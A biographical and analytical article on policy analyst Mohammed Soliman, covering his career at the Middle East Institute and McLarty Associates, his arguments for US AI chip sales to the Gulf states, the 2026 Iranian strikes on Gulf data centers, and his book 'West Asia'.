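# Mohammed Soliman: career, writing on technology and the Middle East, and public standing

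## Education and career

Mohammed Soliman is an Egyptian-born engineer who became a policy analyst in Washington, where he writes about technology and the Middle East. He is a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a think tank, and a director at McLarty Associates, a firm that advises companies on doing business abroad. His book, *West Asia: A New American Grand Strategy in the Middle East*, came out in January 2026.

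People who follow AI policy read Soliman mainly for his work on the Gulf states. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in particular want to become large suppliers of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. They have energy and money, but the most sought-after chips come from American companies, above all Nvidia. Those chips are subject to US export controls, so selling them to certain countries or companies requires a government license. A US licensing decision can therefore speed up or stall a data center in Abu Dhabi.

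On July 10, 2026, the United States made it easier to sell Nvidia chips, military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft to the UAE (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters). New American rules against Chinese technology risks followed, but in November a second Washington think tank, The Washington Institute, warned in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that significant loopholes remained in the Gulf. Iran had also attacked the Gulf states, including data centers there, after US and Israeli strikes on February 28, 2026. At a panel in Washington that June, Soliman said the war would start discussions about data center security but would not change the countries' plans (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*).

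The Middle East Institute, a think tank, is the older of Soliman's two employers. It was founded in 1946 and describes itself as a nonpartisan policy and cultural institute. The other employer, McLarty Associates, was founded by Thomas F. "Mack" McLarty III, who was President Bill Clinton's White House chief of staff, according to *The Man Whispering the Middle East's Future into Washington's Ear*, an admiring profile of Soliman in The National Interest.

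### From Cairo to Georgetown

Soliman grew up in Cairo and earned a Bachelor of Engineering at the Egyptian Aviation Academy. He was a student during the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that brought down Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak in early 2011. In an undated interview with Ideas Beyond Borders, a nonprofit whose advisory board he was then joining, he called this "a transformative experience" and said the revolution had inspired him to connect engineering with policy.

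The National Interest gives a gloomier account of the same years. In it, he starts out as an idealist about democracy, comes to think that structural problems and conflicting interests block reform more than any lack of political will, and ends up a realist about power. Both accounts may well be right. But the profile puts the Arab Spring in the "early aughts" and Soliman's entry into Washington's policy world in the "late aughts", each about a decade too early. His published biographies don't give the year or branch of his engineering degree.

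He told Ideas Beyond Borders that he first worked "in Big Tech in Cairo", without naming a company, and then in consulting. According to the Middle East Institute, he advised local and international businesses on strategy and operations as a consultant. These jobs cannot have lasted long, since he moved to Washington in his mid-twenties.

Soliman graduated with distinction from Georgetown University with a Master of Science in Foreign Service, a professional degree for future diplomats and policy staff. Georgetown's Institute for the Study of Diplomacy keeps a page on him as a Huffington Graduate Fellow for 2018–2019, when he was still a degree candidate concentrating in global politics and security. He researched how the Gulf crisis, in which Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others cut ties with Qatar in 2017, complicated American policy towards Iran. His adviser was Barbara Bodine, a retired ambassador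 who directed the institute. He also co-chaired a student forum on the Middle East and North Africa and held a Junior Centennial Fellowship at the School of Foreign Service.

The Georgetown page lists his research interests as energy, geopolitical risk and grand strategy, not technology. His articles for The Washington Institute between March 2017 and September 2019 also deal with subjects other than technology: Islamic State attacks on Christians, the Egyptian presidential election, Egypt's war on terrorism, Gulf unity against Iran and power-sharing in Sudan.

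Soliman was a country analyst at the Peace Tech Lab at the US Institute of Peace, which was probably the closest he came to technical work in these years. He described the job to Ideas Beyond Borders as forecasting, in which the lab's staff fed publicly available data into statistical models to predict supply chain disruptions in emerging markets. He brought it up when the interviewer asked how AI could serve peacebuilding, and said AI could work as a business tool. He gave no results, so the accuracy of the forecasts is unknown.

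His articles for the Middle East Institute reflect his turn to technology. In the weeks after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, he wrote one about where Iranian hackers might strike next. In others, he discussed the American campaign against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and its implications for the Gulf, and the tension between governments' wish to control the internet and their wish to build digital economies.

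### Titles at the two employers

Most biographies of Soliman are undated, and many share text. At least five organisations state, in almost the same words, that he began as an engineer and then provided "strategic advisory services for local and international businesses". Presumably he or an employer supplied the statement, so the five pages amount to a single source. Such biographies are good evidence of which titles he held and in what order, but poor evidence of when a title changed, and they contain almost nothing about his clients or the results of his advice.

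Dated appearances help with the first of these gaps, because organisers usually print a speaker's title at the time. Soliman took part in an online session run by MBRF, a foundation in Dubai, in September 2020. In October 2023 he spoke at the US Capitol, at the conference that produced the Middle East Policy Council's *AI in the Middle East* (2023). In April 2024 he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and the next month he moderated a webinar, the Middle East Institute's *The Biden Administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2024). An opinion article from that November, Soliman (2024), *To counter China, Trump's administration should build on Biden AI memo*, ends with a note on its author. He then appeared on a podcast that the Middle East Institute (2025) released in May 2025, and at two launches of his reports, the Middle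 East Institute's *The GCC AI Stack* (2025) in December and its *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026) in June.

| Date | At the Middle East Institute | At McLarty Associates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Non-resident scholar, Cyber Program | Senior associate | MBRF |
| October 2023 | Program director | Manager | Middle East Policy Council |
| April 2024 | Program director | No mention | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
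| May 2024 | Program director | No mention | Middle East Institute |
| November 2024 | Program director | "Member" | Soliman |
| May 2025 | Senior fellow | No mention | Middle East Institute |
| December 2025 | Senior fellow | Director | Middle East Institute |
| June 2026 | Senior fellow | Director | Middle East Institute |

A non-resident scholar is an outside affiliate who typically writes for a think tank while earning a living elsewhere, so McLarty was probably Soliman's main job in 2020. Two undated pages from Third Way, a center-left think tank in Washington, partly fill the three-year gap that follows. *Announcement of Mohammed Soliman as Visiting Fellow* lists him as a manager at McLarty but still a non-resident scholar at the Institute, so he was promoted at the firm first. Third Way's second biography says he runs what it calls the Center for Strategy and Emerging Technology at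 the Institute.

### The program he directed

That center and the Strategic Technologies and Cyber Security Program are the same body. The Middle East Institute has kept a copy of the program's page that uses the new name in its text but the old initials, CSET, in its web address. The new name was in use by October 2023. The old initials are easy to misread on a Georgetown graduate's résumé because Georgetown has an unrelated, better-known CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

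The program seems to have grown out of the Middle East Institute's Cybersecurity Initiative, which Mike Sexton used to direct. Sexton also co-edited a book on cyber conflict that the Institute published. The Institute's page for Soliman's program advertised an anthology on cyber warfare in the Middle East, evidently the same book, as the program's own. Sexton later moved to Third Way as an adviser on cyber and AI policy, and appeared on the Capitol panel with Soliman in 2023.

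The program started from the Middle East Institute's premise that the United States and China are in a "tech cold war," and studied what this means for the Middle East. The staff were to examine how new technologies affect the region and which of its countries are becoming technology powers. They were also to "open up opportunities" for cooperation between the United States and leading regional actors. This last task went beyond research and gave the program a policy direction from the outset, which Soliman's writing on the Gulf shares.

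His biographies from these years credit him with leading "a global team of scholars". Two members of the program, Niranjan Shankar and Alicia Chavy, took part in a May 2024 webinar on the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy and its effect on relations with Middle Eastern governments. Both were non-resident, as Soliman had been, and Shankar also worked on security software for cloud services.

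The public record does not show exactly when Soliman stopped directing the program. His article of November 2024 still has the old title, and the Institute introduced him as a senior fellow in its podcast of May 22, 2025, which suggests that his role changed between those dates. However, a program director can also be a senior fellow, and the podcast's hosts may have picked the shorter title. An outside interview used the old title as late as April 2026, though probably from an out-of-date biography. The Middle East Institute's 2026 biography lists him as a senior fellow and does not mention a current or former directorship. The public record also does not show why his title changed, so it is unclear whether the change was a promotion, a step back from management or a side effect of reorganisation.

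Some other organisations still list him as a program director at the Middle East Institute. They include the Foreign Policy Research Institute, where he is a non-resident senior fellow, and ISAIL, an Indian society on AI and law, where he sits on the advisory council. *The realist who saw the end of the Middle East coming*, an April 2026 interview in The Geopolitical Desk, introduces him as director of an "AI and Technology Program" at the Middle East Institute, but its closing note names the old program instead. The interview ran in a series for outside partners, which the site keeps separate from its own editorial analysis. "Senior fellow" is the safer description because the Middle East Institute is better placed to know its own staff.

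### The work at McLarty Associates

According to McLarty Associates, Soliman was a manager in its Middle East and North Africa practice, where he assessed markets, planned how companies could enter them and looked for investment opportunities. He also helped clients with political, policy and regulatory questions and was expected to expand the firm's range of services. Knowledge of governments is a large part of what clients pay for. The firm's senior people include John Negroponte, the first US Director of National Intelligence, and Mick Mulvaney, a chief of staff to President Trump in his first term.

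He became a director sometime between October 2023 and December 2025. The exact date is unclear, partly because McLarty Associates still listed him as "manager" on its team page after other organisations had begun to use the new title. His field also seems to have shifted. AGSI's 2026 biography describes him as advising "investors and companies" on technology, AI, finance and energy, whereas the older McLarty text mentioned only a region.

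Soliman told The Geopolitical Desk that he works with companies that serve India or Africa from Dubai, or that raise money from Gulf sovereign wealth funds to build AI infrastructure in Europe. For about two years he divided his time between Washington and Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. He regards this corporate work as a source for his policy writing. It showed him "real deals, real numbers", and he sees it as part of his job to turn them into literature that policymakers and scholars can use.

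That gives him an advantage over an analyst who knows the Gulf only from documents, but it is also a reason for caution. A company that raises Gulf money for data centers has an interest in how Washington licenses chips, and Soliman writes about how Washington should license them. He and the firm name no clients in these accounts, so readers cannot tell whether a particular article touches on a client's business.

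Soliman's published biographies do not always mention his second job, at McLarty. The one that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published for his testimony omits it, although he was a manager there at the time. The Middle East Institute used nearly the same text, with the same omission, for its webinar a month later, so it was probably a stock biography that nobody adapted for the hearing. The note under his November 2024 article lists both employers.

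### Other posts and awards

His remaining positions are part-time or honorary. Third Way made him its first visiting fellow in national security, to work on digital competition between the United States and China and on the enforcement of cybercrime laws. Visiting fellows there write short pieces and speak at events. At the time, Third Way listed "crypto" first among his subjects and did not list AI, which suggests his AI specialism is recent. He is also a senior associate member of ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, and belongs to its unit on the Persian Gulf.

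He has also been a David Rockefeller Fellow of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for politicians, executives and scholars from North America, Europe and Asia. An earlier version of his Middle East Institute biography also mentions a place on a 2021 list of 50 leaders in national security and foreign affairs from CSIS, another Washington think tank, and a "40 Under 40" award from the Middle East Policy Council. The Open Society Foundation's Civil Society Leadership Award for 2017 appears in Third Way's biographies but not in the later ones from the Institute or McLarty.

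Soliman belonged to a group of experts who advised the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain. The Dutch government launched the Commission in 2023, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies served as its secretariat. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's wording suggests he was a member of the Commission itself, but the Middle East Institute and McLarty both specify the advisory group. The Commission finished its work in September 2025, though biographies from 2026 still list his membership in the present tense.

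## What he has argued since 2023 about AI, chips and the Gulf

Soliman's main argument about AI is that the United States should sell advanced chips to the Gulf states. He reasons that their oil income will probably shrink over the coming decades, and that their governments hope AI can replace part of it. They already have much of what the industry needs. In *From Crude to Compute* (2025), a report for the Middle East Institute, Soliman credits the six states with 32.6% of the world's crude oil reserves, 21.4% of its natural gas and four of its ten largest sovereign wealth funds. They are also close to large markets. By his figures in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), a round trip for data between South Asia and the Gulf takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 between South Asia and the US East Coast.

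The Gulf lacks chips, and American companies design the best ones. If Washington withholds them, Soliman argues, the Gulf will buy from China, and Chinese technology will spread through the African and South Asian markets that the Gulf wants to serve. He therefore wants Washington to allow the sales, on terms that tie the buyers to American hardware, cloud services and security rules.

His case depends heavily on whether China could supply the Gulf and whether the terms of sale would bind the buyers. His treatment of both questions has changed since 2024. He is the only named author of the testimony and reports in which he makes the case at length. The Institute's list of his work omits bylines, so some of the shorter pieces on it may have co-authors.

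### The 2024 testimony

Soliman presented his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) on April 19, at the commission's first hearing on China and the Middle East in more than ten years. In the written text, he denied that the Gulf states were choosing China over the United States. He said they wanted autonomy and would rather avoid the "geopolitical risks and baggage" of China's rivalry with Washington. But they were in a hurry and needed equipment that was ready to install, such as Huawei's cloud data centers. He argued that withholding American AI chips from the Gulf states because of their ties to Beijing would push them closer to Beijing.

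Commissioner Jonathan Stivers, who co-chaired the session, saw those ties differently. In his opening statement in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China and the Middle East* (2024), he warned that Huawei's 5G networks in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which both host American forces, created risks of espionage and coercion.

Soliman made four proposals to the Commission:

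1. The United States should look for benefits in joint technology projects without seeing its Middle Eastern partners only through its rivalry with China.
2. It should start a technology dialogue with them to coordinate compliance and licensing for critical technologies.
3. It should propose small international groups of academics to improve the benchmarks that researchers use to evaluate advanced AI systems, for example in language processing and computer vision.
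4. It should set up scientific working groups to agree on a research agenda and pay for joint projects. He thought the heavy use of hardware, data and energy by systems like ChatGPT needed attention.

Only the technology dialogue bears directly on chip sales. Washington was extending its export controls to fields from AI to biotechnology, and Soliman wanted it to design and manage those controls with the countries they affected. He didn't explain in his prepared statement who would take part, whether a partner could block a rule, or what partners would owe in return. He was a little more cautious in person than on paper, telling the commissioners that the dialogue "could set conditions to create" a coordination mechanism.

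An article that the Middle East Institute lists among his work presents Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42, the UAE's leading AI company, as a new model of competition with China, one that protects American technology while giving partners some of what they want.

### The Trump visit and the November 2025 chip sale

In early 2025 Soliman proposed that the United States and Saudi Arabia move beyond "oil-for-security", the old exchange of energy for American protection, to a partnership on AI. President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE that May. Saudi Arabia announced Humain, its state-backed AI company, a day before he landed, and Soliman took the timing as a sign that the shift had begun.

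Trump rescinded the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of controls on chip exports, on the day he reached Riyadh, according to Phenomenal World (2026), a political economy publication. The Saudis pledged up to $1 trillion of investment in the United States and secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In his 2026 primer for the Middle East Institute, Soliman describes a relationship moving from a narrow quid pro quo towards shared technical standards and safeguards. Phenomenal World calls Trump's approach transactional and aimed partly at self-enrichment. An investment pledge in return for chips does look a lot like a quid pro quo, though shared standards could still follow.

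The US Commerce Department went further on November 19, 2025, when it authorized exports of advanced chips to both G42 and Humain. This is the clearest example of what Soliman had been asking for, because it gave well-funded, state-backed Gulf companies the license they still needed to buy American chips. In a policy memo for the Middle East Institute, he called the sale a core part of Trump's "Compute Diplomacy".

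The memo gives the limit as 35,000 Blackwell chips (GB300s) for "both companies". This most naturally means 35,000 each, or 70,000 in total, but it could mean a shared limit. In his report the following month, Soliman expected the Gulf's buildout to stay in the "single-digit-million-chip range" for several years, so even 70,000 chips would be at most 7% of it. That buildout needs many more approvals, and a later administration could refuse them.

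The US has since loosened its rules for the UAE, as Freifeld reported in July 2026, and then introduced new rules against Chinese technology risks. The Washington Institute argues that the new rules still leave significant loopholes in the Gulf.

### The December 2025 report

*From Crude to Compute* turns the argument into a plan. The General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an American venture capital firm, supported the work. The paper is about the "AI stack", Soliman's term for the layers an AI industry needs, from energy and hardware to talent and regulation. He took the word "stack" from India Stack, India's shared systems for digital identity, payments and data.

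Soliman wants each Gulf state to build data centers quickly on its own, with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the lead, and then to link the centers into a regional network. As an example, he suggests a language model in Arabic and English. Data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia would do the initial training, each state would store its own data at home, and all six states could use the model. He also proposes a joint investment fund and a single set of rules for moving data across borders.

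Soliman proposes using the connection between the Gulf states' power grids to supply data centers, which would require a large expansion. The connection has a maximum capacity of 1.2 gigawatts and is kept for emergencies, while the AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts by itself. Gulf governments also compete with one another. Soliman answers that they began to consider joint air defenses after the 2025 attack on Doha, so shared compute is less far-fetched than it sounds. It is plausible that cooperation on defense makes cooperation on compute more likely, but the evidence is fairly thin, because countries can share radar data and still fight over who gets the data center.

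He asks Washington to sign a formal AI agreement with the Gulf states and name them "trusted AI allies". He would also speed up reviews of their investments in American AI by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign deals for security risks. He does set conditions here, covering end users, on-site personnel, the physical location of assets and the choice of technology partners.

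He is much less specific about chips. He mentions safeguards in general terms but asks for lighter and faster approvals. This seems the wrong way round, because the main security worry about a Gulf data center is who will use its chips and whether the chips will stay there. His investment conditions would address that worry.

Soliman estimates that the Gulf could account for 5–10% of the AI chips newly deployed worldwide over the next decade, but shows no calculation. In the primer, he expects the world to try to add 200–300 gigawatts of AI capacity within five years, and puts the combined plans of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar at 8–10 gigawatts. If the three countries built all of it in time, that would be roughly 3–5% of the total.

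The report also weakens his 2024 claim to the Commission that Gulf governments would buy what they needed from China or the United States. Soliman now concedes that China cannot yet make or deploy advanced chips for gigawatt-scale projects. Huawei can compete for smaller customers who care about price, but the Gulf has no second supplier for its largest data centers. He treats this as a reason for the United States to hurry, because it has a few years to "lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem" before China catches up.

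### The objection about dependence

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, China's chip shortage. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), which Foreign Policy published days before Trump's visit, they argued that the shortage gives Washington time to drive a hard bargain.

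They worry most that the United States, after half a century of trying to free itself from Middle Eastern oil, could become dependent on the region again by moving its most important AI infrastructure to autocratic states with growing ties to China. They acknowledge that G42 removed Huawei technology as part of its Microsoft deal, which Soliman had held up as a model. But it bothers them that China, which usually objects when a country drops its technology, didn't protest.

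Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would let American companies build some data centers in the Gulf with local partners, but would keep the companies' largest and most sophisticated operations in the United States. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors, adopt their own export controls and let American officials verify how they use the technology.

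Soliman replied in Foreign Policy on July 2, 2025. In a passage that the Middle East Institute reproduced, he warned that rejecting the UAE and Saudi Arabia out of suspicion, or because they are not democracies, would leave a vacuum for China to fill. *From Crude to Compute* later cites their article as suggesting that the United States build AI infrastructure "exclusively among traditional allies", which does not fully match their position and omits the bargain they were willing to make. He argues for building in the United States, in allied countries and in the Gulf at the same time, because demand for compute is growing too fast for any one of them to meet.

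Soliman is right if American companies have more chips than they can power, because a data center in Abu Dhabi would then add to the world's compute. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy believe there are too few chips, in which case the data center would just move compute out of the United States. They expect faster permits to solve most of the American energy problem, and think Canada or Norway could help with the rest.

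Soliman has taken both sides of this question. In December 2025 he described chips as a "de facto cap on global scaling" and accepted that, in theory, each one sent to the Gulf could mean one fewer for Europe or another ally. He proposed building more factories, possibly including one in the Gulf run by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but new factories would do little to ease the shortage in the next few years. In the primer he wrote that the true constraint would be energy. Perhaps he means that chips are the constraint now and energy will be later, but the two sides disagree about current chip sales.

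The primer also contains his most direct answer on dependence. He argues that oil infrastructure was scarce and hard to replace, whereas companies can copy data, move work between sites and rebuild. The United States could therefore benefit from Gulf compute without having to defend it as it once defended oil. This is a reasonable answer to the loss of one data center, but it is less convincing if a host government threatens to restrict access to many at once. Even then, on his own figures, the Gulf's share of world capacity would be too small for anything like an oil embargo. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* lists dependence among the risks of placing AI infrastructure abroad, and adds that Iran and its allies, who had attacked pipelines and refineries in earlier conflicts, could target data centers.

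### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

The Middle East Institute dates the primer February 26, 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and in early March Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. In an article for the Institute that May, Soliman wrote that two had been hit, one in the UAE and one in Bahrain. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* counts three, two of them in the UAE, and by July Soliman was also giving the number as three.

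He argued that the strikes had not ended the Gulf's AI plans, because the war had not changed the capital, energy and geography they were based on. Sovereign wealth funds invest for generations and are harder to frighten than ordinary investors. He pointed to Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under threat of invasion, and to Ukraine, whose defense technology industry grew under Russian bombardment. Neither comparison is very close. Ukraine's companies were building weapons their country needed to survive, while an American cloud company can put its next data center in Texas instead.

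Still, he admitted that the Gulf's reputation for safety had suffered, and he called the strikes the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's services. Some American cloud companies were waiting to see how the war ended. Attacks on Gulf power plants could also weaken the region's advantage in cheap electricity, though that had not happened.

His view of defense changed more. In February he had played down the need to protect Gulf compute, but in May he wanted governments to give its protection the same priority as that of energy facilities, through an agreement with the United States or a collective Gulf system. He also asked for dispersed sites, backup power and cooling, and possibly air defenses for individual data centers. If American forces help guard them, the new US-Gulf relationship starts to resemble the old exchange of oil for security.

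Soliman considers the task feasible because, by his figures up to May 6, the Gulf states' defenses stopped about 93% of 2,201 ballistic missiles and 95% of 5,208 drones. The other 403 got through, and only a few were enough to disrupt banking and payments across the region. CSIS is less hopeful. Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, and companies about to start new projects now have to consider the cost of war insurance.

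By June he sounded more certain about the American companies. They "aren't going to walk away", he said at the Washington panel that Combs reported on, because businesses in the Gulf had already priced in the risk. He expected some future data centers to go underground. Some evidence supported his optimism. The UAE had received its first shipments of Nvidia chips in May, and its largest project remained on schedule. But these commitments predated the war, so they are weak evidence about the next round of investment. He conceded to the German broadcaster DW that the "political risk profile" had changed, but again said the fundamentals had not.

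In July he returned to Foreign Policy with the same argument. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026), he disputed the idea that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. According to the magazine's summary, he cites Ukraine as a counterexample and wants the Gulf to copy how Kyiv protected its digital infrastructure from Russia.

### Risks from AI itself

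Soliman has written very little about the risks of AI itself, as opposed to the risk of China getting ahead or obtaining American chips. In late 2023, an article on the Middle East Institute's list of his work welcomed the AI Safety Summit, which British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had convened the month before, as a diplomatic milestone. The article added that the summit's effect would depend on whether countries could navigate the many competing efforts to govern AI.

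In 2025 the Middle East Institute sent the US government five recommendations for its AI Action Plan, with the stated aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI while addressing "ethical, regulatory, and infrastructural imperatives". The submission is on Soliman's page but went out in the Institute's name, so it is hard to know how much of it reflects his views.

The primer has a few sentences on the subject, in a text box that explains what AI is. Soliman notes that language models make mistakes, especially without human oversight. After a passage on drug discovery and new materials, he says other researchers worry about social, economic, security and environmental harm, and that there are "more questions than answers" about where the technology is going. He cites articles on AI's effects on society, job losses, environmental damage and the secure use of AI agents in business. None of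 their titles refers to people losing control of advanced AI.

He comes closest to proposing a safety policy in *From Crude to Compute*, where he recommends that every Gulf state set up a system for testing AI products before release. He presents it mainly as a service to developers, alongside regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under supervision. Elsewhere in the report, he counts the Gulf's lighter regulation as an advantage over Europe.

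## His book "West Asia" and its reviews

Soliman's case for selling chips to the Gulf is part of a larger argument about American strategy. In *West Asia: A New American Grand Strategy in the Middle East*, he asks officials to stop treating "the Middle East" as a separate region and to think instead in terms of West Asia, which runs from the Mediterranean to the Indo-Pacific and includes India. He wants the United States to organize coalitions there whose members would take over much of the work American forces do now.

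The publisher lists the edition of Soliman (2025), *West Asia*, as dating from November 2025, and the American launch followed early in 2026. He therefore finished the book before the war with Iran, and several reviewers have tested it against that war.

### The 2021 essay

In *An Indo-Abrahamic alliance on the rise*, Soliman (2021) argued that India, Israel and the UAE were forming an alliance that few people had noticed. History and religion had long kept them apart. India wanted the goodwill of Muslim countries and supported the Palestinians, while the UAE was close to India's enemy, Pakistan. After the Cold War the three countries began to do business with one another, but mostly for convenience. India wanted Emirati oil and jobs, for example, and the UAE saw Israel as a channel to Washington.

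In Soliman's account, Turkey did much to turn these dealings into an alliance. Its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted to replace Saudi Arabia as leader of the Muslim world and backed Pakistan in its dispute with India over Kashmir. India and the UAE gained a common rival as Pakistan moved closer to Turkey. Israel and the UAE already shared a fear of Turkey and Iran, and in 2020 they normalized relations under the Abraham Accords. Soliman also pointed to military ties, noting that India took part in an air exercise hosted by the UAE in March 2021.

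He acknowledged that the three governments had not embraced the grouping as a formal bloc, and he called Saudi Arabia's position a "critical challenge". The grouping appealed to Washington as a way to "do more with less" in the region.

Moment's *The Strategist Who Called It* (2026), a profile in an American Jewish magazine, credits Soliman with anticipating the alliances behind the Abraham Accords years before the signing. Soliman's essay came out ten months after the Accords and takes them as its starting point, so it isn't evidence for that claim. It did precede the 2022 launch of I2U2, which joined India, Israel and the UAE with the United States. Soliman told Moment that the group was one of the first concrete results of the logic he had described.

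His account of Pakistan has held up less well. In 2021 he thought Pakistan's rift with the UAE might have come to outweigh their old friendship. In April 2026 he told The Geopolitical Desk that Pakistan had regained its importance through its defense ties with Saudi Arabia and its part in wartime diplomacy.

The book allows more for such changes. Soliman describes an Indo-Abrahamic order that also includes Saudi Arabia and Egypt, alongside an "Indo-Islamic" one that Turkey leads and Pakistan supports. He expects the two to cooperate as well as compete. This view is more realistic than a simple contest between blocs but harder to disprove, since almost any deal in the region would fit it.

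### Why he includes India

The American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan introduced the term "Middle East" in 1902 while writing about Britain's need to keep Russia away from the Persian Gulf and India. Soliman thinks the name still encourages Washington to see the Gulf mainly as a source of oil and to overlook its ties to Asia.

Moment puts India's annual trade at about $100 billion with the UAE and $50 billion with Saudi Arabia, compared with $120 billion with the whole European Union. Soliman told The Geopolitical Desk that India gets more than half of its imported crude oil from the Gulf. Over eight million Indians live there, and the money they send home is worth roughly 3% of India's GDP.

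Soliman's model for redrawing the map is Shinzo Abe, the late Japanese prime minister, who described the Pacific and Indian Oceans as a single strategic area in a 2007 speech to India's parliament. That area later became familiar as the "Indo-Pacific". Soliman wants to do the same for the waters and coasts farther west. He also presents West Asia as something old. *West Asia* (2026), the Middle East Institute's announcement of a launch event, describes the return of an Asian system that existed before the Portuguese landed in India.

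The trade figures support this argument better than the history does. Merchants crossed the Arabian Sea in 1400, but that is little reason to expect India and the Gulf states to share a security policy now. The trade figures, however, concern only India and the Gulf. For Iraq, Lebanon and Syria, Soliman relies on "spillover", meaning that Gulf money will reach them if they become stable enough to use it.

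### Order-building and the limits of American power

Soliman uses "nation-building" to mean trying to remake another country's government and society. In *The realpolitik of West Asia*, an interview with the Italian foreign affairs outlet Decode39, he said that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan rested on a mistaken premise, so better plans or more money could not have saved them. He considers Iraq the worse disaster because the invasion shattered the regional balance of power and gave Iran about twenty years of momentum.

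Order-building tries to shape relations among governments without changing the governments themselves. The United States would help secure trade routes, support regional powers that can enforce agreements, and set incentives that discourage escalation. Coalition members would not need to be democracies or share an ideology. Martinengo (2026), in *Recensione del libro “West Asia”*, a largely admiring review on the Italian site Geopolitica.info, reports that Soliman calls this approach "leading from within".

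Soliman thinks the United States cannot secure its interests in West Asia alone because other countries have grown stronger and its own resources are finite. He cites the British Empire as a power that took on more than it could sustain. Forces that the United States keeps in the Gulf are unavailable in the Pacific, where he sees the main contest with China.

He applies the same reasoning to AI. He told Decode39 that one gigawatt of compute can cost more than $30 billion, and in the book he doubts that the United States has enough capital, energy and land for its AI companies. This doubt is why he disagrees with Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who would keep the most important data centers in the United States.

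### The coalitions he proposes

Soliman's technology plan starts from what he calls the "Compute Triangle": reliable energy, data centers and semiconductors. A country needs access to all three to build and run AI at scale. In his view, neither the Gulf nor the United States has enough of all three on its own, which gives them a reason to form a coalition.

He makes several proposals for it:

- **A technology "Datalogue".** The United States and the Gulf states would hold regular talks on data and digital infrastructure. They would build on a 2022 US-UAE statement about data flows across borders and on the AI partnership that the two countries announced in May 2025.
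- **Linked electricity grids.** The Gulf states would fully integrate their grids and extend the connection to Egypt.
- **AI clusters from the UAE to Egypt.** Saudi Arabia's would grow up around Humain, and Egypt's around the industrial zones along the Suez Canal. Soliman told The Geopolitical Desk that Egypt cannot match the Gulf's spending but has plenty of engineers, especially in chip design.

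Under an "AI-First Doctrine", the United States would back all this. Soliman compares it to the Carter Doctrine, President Jimmy Carter's 1980 commitment to defend the Persian Gulf by force if necessary, which he says underwrote the region's oil infrastructure. The comparison fits poorly with his February 2026 primer, which played down the need to defend Gulf compute. He may mean only diplomatic and financial support, but a doctrine modeled on Carter's could lead Gulf governments to expect more.

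The security plan has separate tiers for air defense, maritime security and counterterrorism, so a country could join one without joining the others. Air defense comes first. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, would bring together the members' defense chiefs to design a common strategy.

Moment cites a precedent from April 2024, when Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE coordinated with Israel and the United States against an Iranian missile attack on Israel. The American Conservative's *The Middle East Has Become the New ‘West Asia’* (2026) is less encouraging about such cooperation, which the American military still had to organize. Soliman wants the United States to be an "offshore balancer", a power that keeps a light presence and relies on local partners, but at least in air defense, it would have a lot to do before it could step back.

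### The book and the war with Iran

On February 11, 2026, Soliman recorded a podcast with Czekaj and Taylor (2026), *From the Middle East to West Asia*, about why the United States should turn from nation-building to order-building. Seventeen days later, the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran and killing its supreme leader.

The most searching review is American Affairs' *Reverse Engineering the New Middle East* (2026), by the technology analyst Vincent Carchidi. The Middle East Institute once listed Carchidi as a non-resident scholar in the program that Soliman directed. The institute's later author page for him, *Vincent Carchidi*, includes the same AI Action Plan submission as Soliman's page. Given these ties, his criticisms probably deserve more weight than his praise.

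Carchidi credits Soliman with warning that even if Israel attacked Iran alone, Tehran would probably assume American complicity and retaliate against American targets in the region, endangering the Gulf's infrastructure and trade. The war bore this out. Gulf governments had also seen the danger and, according to an Associated Press report that Carchidi cites, complained that Washington had ignored their warnings.

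He also thinks the war supports the call for shared air defense. Early in the fighting, Israel sent an Iron Dome missile-defense battery and several dozen troops to the UAE. This was a striking step for two countries that had no formal relations until 2020, but one battery sent in an emergency is far from an integrated system.

Carchidi mainly criticizes Soliman's interpretation of President Trump's May 2025 visit to the Gulf. Soliman took it as a sign that Washington had recognized the region's importance and would consistently pursue technology diplomacy there. Nine months later, without much consultation, Washington started a war that led to Iranian missile strikes on its Gulf partners. The lack of notice offended Saudi and Emirati officials, although by late March they were privately urging Trump to fight on until Iran was decisively defeated.

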